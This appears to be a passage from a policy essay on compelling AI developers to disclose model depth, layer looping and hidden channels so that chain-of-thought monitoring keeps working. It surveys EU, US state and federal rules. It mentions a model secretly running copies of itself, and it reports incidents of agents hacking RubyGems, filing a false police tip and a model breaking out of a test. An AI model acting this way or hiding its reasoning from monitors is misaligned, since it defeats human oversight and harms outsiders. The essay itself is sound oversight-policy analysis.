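Delaying publication can help a little. The evaluator could learn about the prototype immediately and publish the figure six months later. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Bucknall and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given level of performance would have fallen by about 40% by then, and the company would have had time to use its lead. But outside scientists would have six months less to study the danger, and the company might have released the model in the meantime. The delay would be easier to justify for a prototype that stayed in the laboratory than for one already doing much of the company's work.

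The other remaining weakness is that reviewers remember what they see, but companies can limit the damage by showing them less. To check a limit on depth, an evaluator needs to know little beyond the number of layers, how many times they loop, and which channels bypass text. It doesn't need to know how the company trained the loops to work well, which may be the hardest part to copy. A company would have a strong case for keeping its training methods secret, but that case wouldn't justify refusing to say how many times its layers run.

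## Who could require disclosure, and on what terms

No law in Europe or the United States yet requires an AI company to report how much latent reasoning its architectures allow. The European Union comes closest, because its AI regulator can demand a description of a model's architecture. The United States relies mostly on voluntary commitments and on state laws that address the subject indirectly, though members of Congress have proposed stronger rules.

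### What the companies have promised

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that require a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until researchers can learn as much from interpreting models' internal states as from reading the chain of thought. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so the recommendation is the closest the industry has to a shared norm on architecture.

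But all else is rarely equal, since companies loop a model's layers to improve the model. The Forum calls the harm to monitoring a significant drawback but accepts that other considerations may override it, so a company could build a model with ten loops and still claim to have followed the advice. The Forum wants developers to report the results of monitorability tests, but it doesn't ask them to disclose architectures or let anyone check them. It also declines to recommend publishing raw chains of thought, in case public scrutiny leads companies to tidy them up. Publishing a depth figure doesn't carry that risk, because a company could improve the figure only by building a shallower model or finding a flaw in the counting method.

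OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but Astra's system card includes an exception that Gizmodo left out. OpenAI could go past the limit if it had "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", which means other evidence that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. This exception is reasonable in principle, because readable reasoning is only one way to check whether a model behaves well. However, OpenAI would decide both where the limit is and whether the other evidence is good enough.

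OpenAI could have set a numerical limit, since it already measures some of what worries it. In one set of tests, it tells models to follow a rule about how they write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had set the limit at 30% before training Astra, everyone could have seen that Astra exceeded it.

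As of early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to have publicly accepted or rejected Redwood Research's proposal. But in November, OpenAI published some of the kind of evidence Redwood wanted companies to share. The research examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect what models can do without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they write, which are two indirect measures of monitorability. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Readers who learn that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning still need to know whether the company's own models include those changes.

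Companies sometimes volunteer figures that rivals could learn from. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity scores for their pretrained models.

OpenAI has also agreed to a pilot that could lead to deeper access. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes a scheme in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims. One such claim is that the company's monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment", such as a model secretly running copies of itself on the company's computers. To judge this claim properly, evaluators need to know how much of the plan the model could work out without writing it down, so they would have a good reason to ask about loops and hidden channels.

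That would be a big improvement on the usual terms. Apollo Research, the evaluator behind the pilot, had three days to test Astra before its release and could see the chain of thought on two of those days. Partly because it had so little time, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

### What the EU can already demand

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists what developers of general-purpose models must document, including the model's architecture, its number of parameters, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. Developers must give this information to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request, but they don't have to publish it.

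The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of the architecture must be. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, includes a standard form that recommends about 20 words for this description. A company that runs its model's layers twice could write "a mixture-of-experts transformer with 100 layers," which would fit easily but would not reveal the repetition.

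Developers of the most capable models have to provide more. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that by the time a model goes on the market, signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report that includes reports from external evaluators and five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code also asks for a high-level description of the model's architecture and an account of how the model differs from the developer's other models. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. If it followed the Code when it launched Astra in Europe, the AI Office has had a description of Astra's architecture since about September and may already know whether the model loops.

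The AI Office can also ask for further documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access that extends to source code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The EU could therefore order something very like a depth check under existing law, provided the AI Office justified it as necessary for assessing compliance or a systemic risk. The Code lists "transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among emerging safety measures, which would help the AI Office make that case.

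Under Article 78 of the Act, officials and the experts they appoint must protect trade secrets (including source code), request only the information that is strictly necessary, store it securely, and delete it when they no longer need it. These terms suit an architecture check well, because it requires few facts. But they also make it doubtful that the AI Office could publish a depth figure it had obtained if the company objected.

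A larger gap is that the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and its preamble suggests that purely internal use will often fall outside it too. A company might therefore never have to file a European report on a model like the unreleased prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face.

### Indirect routes through American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to disclose architecture details. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these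 risks.

A discussion of latent reasoning would fit naturally in each of these documents. A company that relies on reading chains of thought to control its internal agents could hardly explain its oversight without saying whether the agents have to write their reasoning down. But the law largely lets companies decide what to include. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called most existing frameworks "inadequate, barely better than nothing" in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

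SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Nobody routinely checks the documents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned before passing the law, described its approach as "trust but verify", but California has so far not verified what companies say about architecture.

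SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, which could cover some claims about architecture. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the model's greater control over its chain of thought. If OpenAI knew this was false, California's attorney general might have a case. However, the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that said nothing about its architecture would run no risk. A ban on false statements without a duty to report could make companies less willing to volunteer information the way Pachocki did on X.

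The law also gives whistleblowers only limited protection. It protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer who had only helped build an unlisted prototype might not qualify, and METR isn't among the recipients the law lists.

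New York and Illinois will soon have similar laws. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

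The Illinois audits would supply the outside verification that California lacks. But if auditors mainly compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the company could keep architecture out of the audit by omitting it from the framework. A state could fix this with a small amendment requiring every framework to explain how the company identifies designs that allow much more latent reasoning and what it does before adopting one. This would give auditors commitments to check and would be close to the policy document Redwood wants.

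### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

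The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards for the controls. The order is awkward, but it leaves time to include architecture in the standards. An internal control is a procedure that stops staff from doing something important without approval, and a limit on loops would make a good one. The standards could require a company to record the number of loops and the hidden channels of each advanced model, and have a named executive approve any increase. Auditors could check the records without publishing anything.

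It is less clear how independent these auditors will be. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body to oversee the auditors. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies. Without a similar body, auditors hired by different companies may disagree about what an audit involves.

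Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table's last column shows how an architecture check might fit into each.

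| Proposal | Distinctive features | Where an architecture check could fit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | In the evaluations, if the regulator asks for design details |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | In the application for approval, which would come late and could miss internal prototypes |
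| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; most measures take 18 months to start | During development, since evaluators would already be on site |
| Amodei's plan | Mandatory risk assessments; outside testing; evaluators inside labs; government power to block risky training; a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Before training, and again during the wait |

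Evaluators inside the company would be most useful for this purpose, because they could see prototypes and hear about design decisions while the company could still change them. They could also notice things nobody had thought to ask about in a questionnaire.

Liability gives companies a reason to keep their agents monitorable, because they have to pay for the agents' misconduct, but this incentive might be weaker than it seems. If courts required victims to prove what an agent was doing, or that the company should have foreseen it, an opaque design could protect the company from lawsuits, because a model that reasons in hidden states leaves less evidence. A law could avoid this by making the company liable whether or not anyone can reconstruct the agent's reasoning.

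David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He has a point about architecture rules, because a company that doesn't loop its models would benefit from a law against looping. The objection applies less to a duty to report depth, which would cost companies little and wouldn't restrict what they build. Lawmakers could also limit it to the largest developers.

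### Choices in drafting a requirement

Existing laws mostly use computing power to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Such thresholds are easy to apply before training finishes, but they can miss a model that reaches the frontier with less computing power, for instance by learning from another model's outputs. Redwood's test, which compares an internal model with the best public model of six months earlier, avoids this problem but requires someone to measure the model's abilities first. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier more broadly, as systems no more than a year behind the best. A law could cover any model that meets either a computing or a capability threshold. Lawmakers should be wary of exempting companies with low revenue, since a well-funded start-up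 with no products could work for years on an extremely deep model.

A disclosure rule could require reports at each product launch or on fixed dates. At a launch, safety staff are busiest and the company is least willing to change its plans, and a company could avoid reporting a model by keeping it internal. Fixed dates would cover internal models and give staff time to do the work properly, but a company could adopt a new architecture the day after filing and not have to report it until the next deadline.

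A sensible rule would combine Redwood's six-monthly reports with a brief notice whenever a company starts a near-frontier training run that adds loops or hidden channels. The EU's precedent for early notice is its requirement that developers tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training is complete.

A regulator can compel a company to disclose its architecture and punish it for lying, but may lack staff who can read a model's code. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, would be an unusual recipient for a description of hidden states because it mostly prepares for earthquakes and fires. A private evaluator such as METR has the expertise but needs the company's consent. Government bodies with the expertise also make mistakes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*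 (2026) acknowledges that one of the recent incidents involving misbehaving agents happened during the institute's own testing.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* suggests review by the safety teams of rival companies, which might have found problems in OpenAI's internal model that OpenAI missed. These teams would understand the design better than almost anyone, but they are also the people a company least wants to show it to. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a more far-reaching plan from the AI Futures Project, an agreement between the United States and China under which everyone could see almost anything that one AI researcher can see, including architecture designs. Evaluators would then need no special access, but companies would have no trade secrets left.

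For depth, it would probably be best to divide the work between the regulator and an accredited evaluator. The regulator would order the report, the evaluator would inspect the design on the company's premises, and the regulator would receive only the depth figure, the number of loops and the evaluator's opinion. This would keep the full design out of government files, where hackers might find it.

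American lawmakers would have to decide in advance what would stay secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure. Lawmakers would therefore be much safer specifying from the start which figures will become public than promising secrecy and disclosing them later.

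Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to a company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators, and a shortened version to everyone else. The public version for depth could fit on one page, with a rounded figure, the counting method, the date, and whether the evaluator confirmed the figure. The law should give the evaluator the right to publish that page. METR had no such right when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. This right is one of the main things a statute could offer that a voluntary arrangement usually doesn't.

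California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation for giving a false account, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million. The state fines might embarrass a company but wouldn't affect its decisions about architecture.

Personal responsibility could matter more. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies must certify their financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A chief scientist could similarly certify that a depth report is accurate and that the list of models is complete. Certifying the list is important because a missing prototype is harder to detect than a wrong figure.

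Heavy penalties also have a drawback, because a chief scientist who risks prison will ask a lawyer to make the report as vague as possible. The regulator should therefore prescribe the format, and companies should be able to correct honest mistakes without punishment if they do so promptly. Companies will make some of these mistakes because the depth of an unusual model is difficult to count.

### Whether to compel disclosure at all

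Four rival companies voluntarily gave METR architecture information for its spring review, something no law has achieved. Companies may be more candid with an evaluator that cannot fine them. Evaluators can also change their questions in a week, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passing.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks evaluators could usefully audit companies and verify their commitments, but worries that talk of doing so is premature. Companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If lawmakers wrote standards now, they might give official approval to measures that turn out to mean very little.

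Cotra's objection holds for most claims about loss of control, but not for depth, which is a number with a published definition. It does apply to a legal limit on depth, which would be a guess because nobody has established how much depth is dangerous. This favours a law that requires companies to report depth and leaves the limit until there is more evidence. Pachocki wants mandatory safety bars for continued development, and regular reports would help people decide where to set a bar on depth, if there is to be one.

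The voluntary system is weak because companies can leave it. A company with an ordinary design loses little by cooperating with METR, but one that has just built a model with 1,000 latent steps has a strong reason to postpone its next review, and outsiders would learn only that the review was late. A law is most useful for dealing with this second company. The people at risk also can't negotiate for themselves. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and lists incidents from this year in which AI agents harmed outsiders. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test and hacked several companies. None of the victims had a contract that entitled them to ask how the agents worked.

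A legal limit would create a serious danger of gaming. Suppose regulators capped NLS depth at 12,000 steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's harmless rescaling procedure alone would put it over the cap. The invented model with 100 layers and 93 steps per layer could run 29 of its layers twice and remain legal, at 11,997 steps. Its developer could also increase its unwritten reasoning through better pretraining, without adding depth. Some of the effort companies put into satisfying the rule would make models no easier to monitor.

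A duty to report depth would give companies less reason to manipulate the figure than a limit would, since no particular number brings a penalty. Companies would still want to look good, so a regulator should also ask for test results, such as no-CoT time horizons. A company that kept its depth low while its models rapidly improved at unwritten reasoning would then have to report both trends.

A fixed measure would also go out of date. At the 22% annual growth that Sheffield and colleagues project, the figure for the invented model's successors would rise from 9,300 to 17,000, the top of the range for today's open models, in about three years, even without looping. New designs may also make the definition obsolete. Instead of writing a formula into the statute, legislators could require companies to disclose the facts behind it: the layers, the loops, and everything besides text that passes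 between steps. A regulator could then update the formula through guidance and recalculate old figures from the records. This is perhaps the best practical argument for showing evaluators some of the architecture, because if a company reports only a number, the regulator has to ask for a new one each time the method changes.

Any rule will bind only some countries. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that sell models there, and American laws cover most of the leading developers, but Chinese companies could ignore an American rule. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* concedes that its own proposal has this limit but argues that a domestic rule would still help, because the race it wants to slow is mainly between American labs.

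The objection about competition with China is weaker for disclosure than for a limit or a pause. An American company doesn't fall behind by showing its design to an evaluator, as long as the design stays secret. The strongest Chinese developers also release the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can already calculate those models' depth. The main imbalance is that Chinese companies wouldn't have to disclose anything about their unreleased prototypes.

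If countries eventually limited depth, each would want proof that the others were complying. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together on the technology. The institutes could start by agreeing on one way to count depth. This would require no treaty or exchange of secrets, and a company operating in several countries could prepare one report for all of them.
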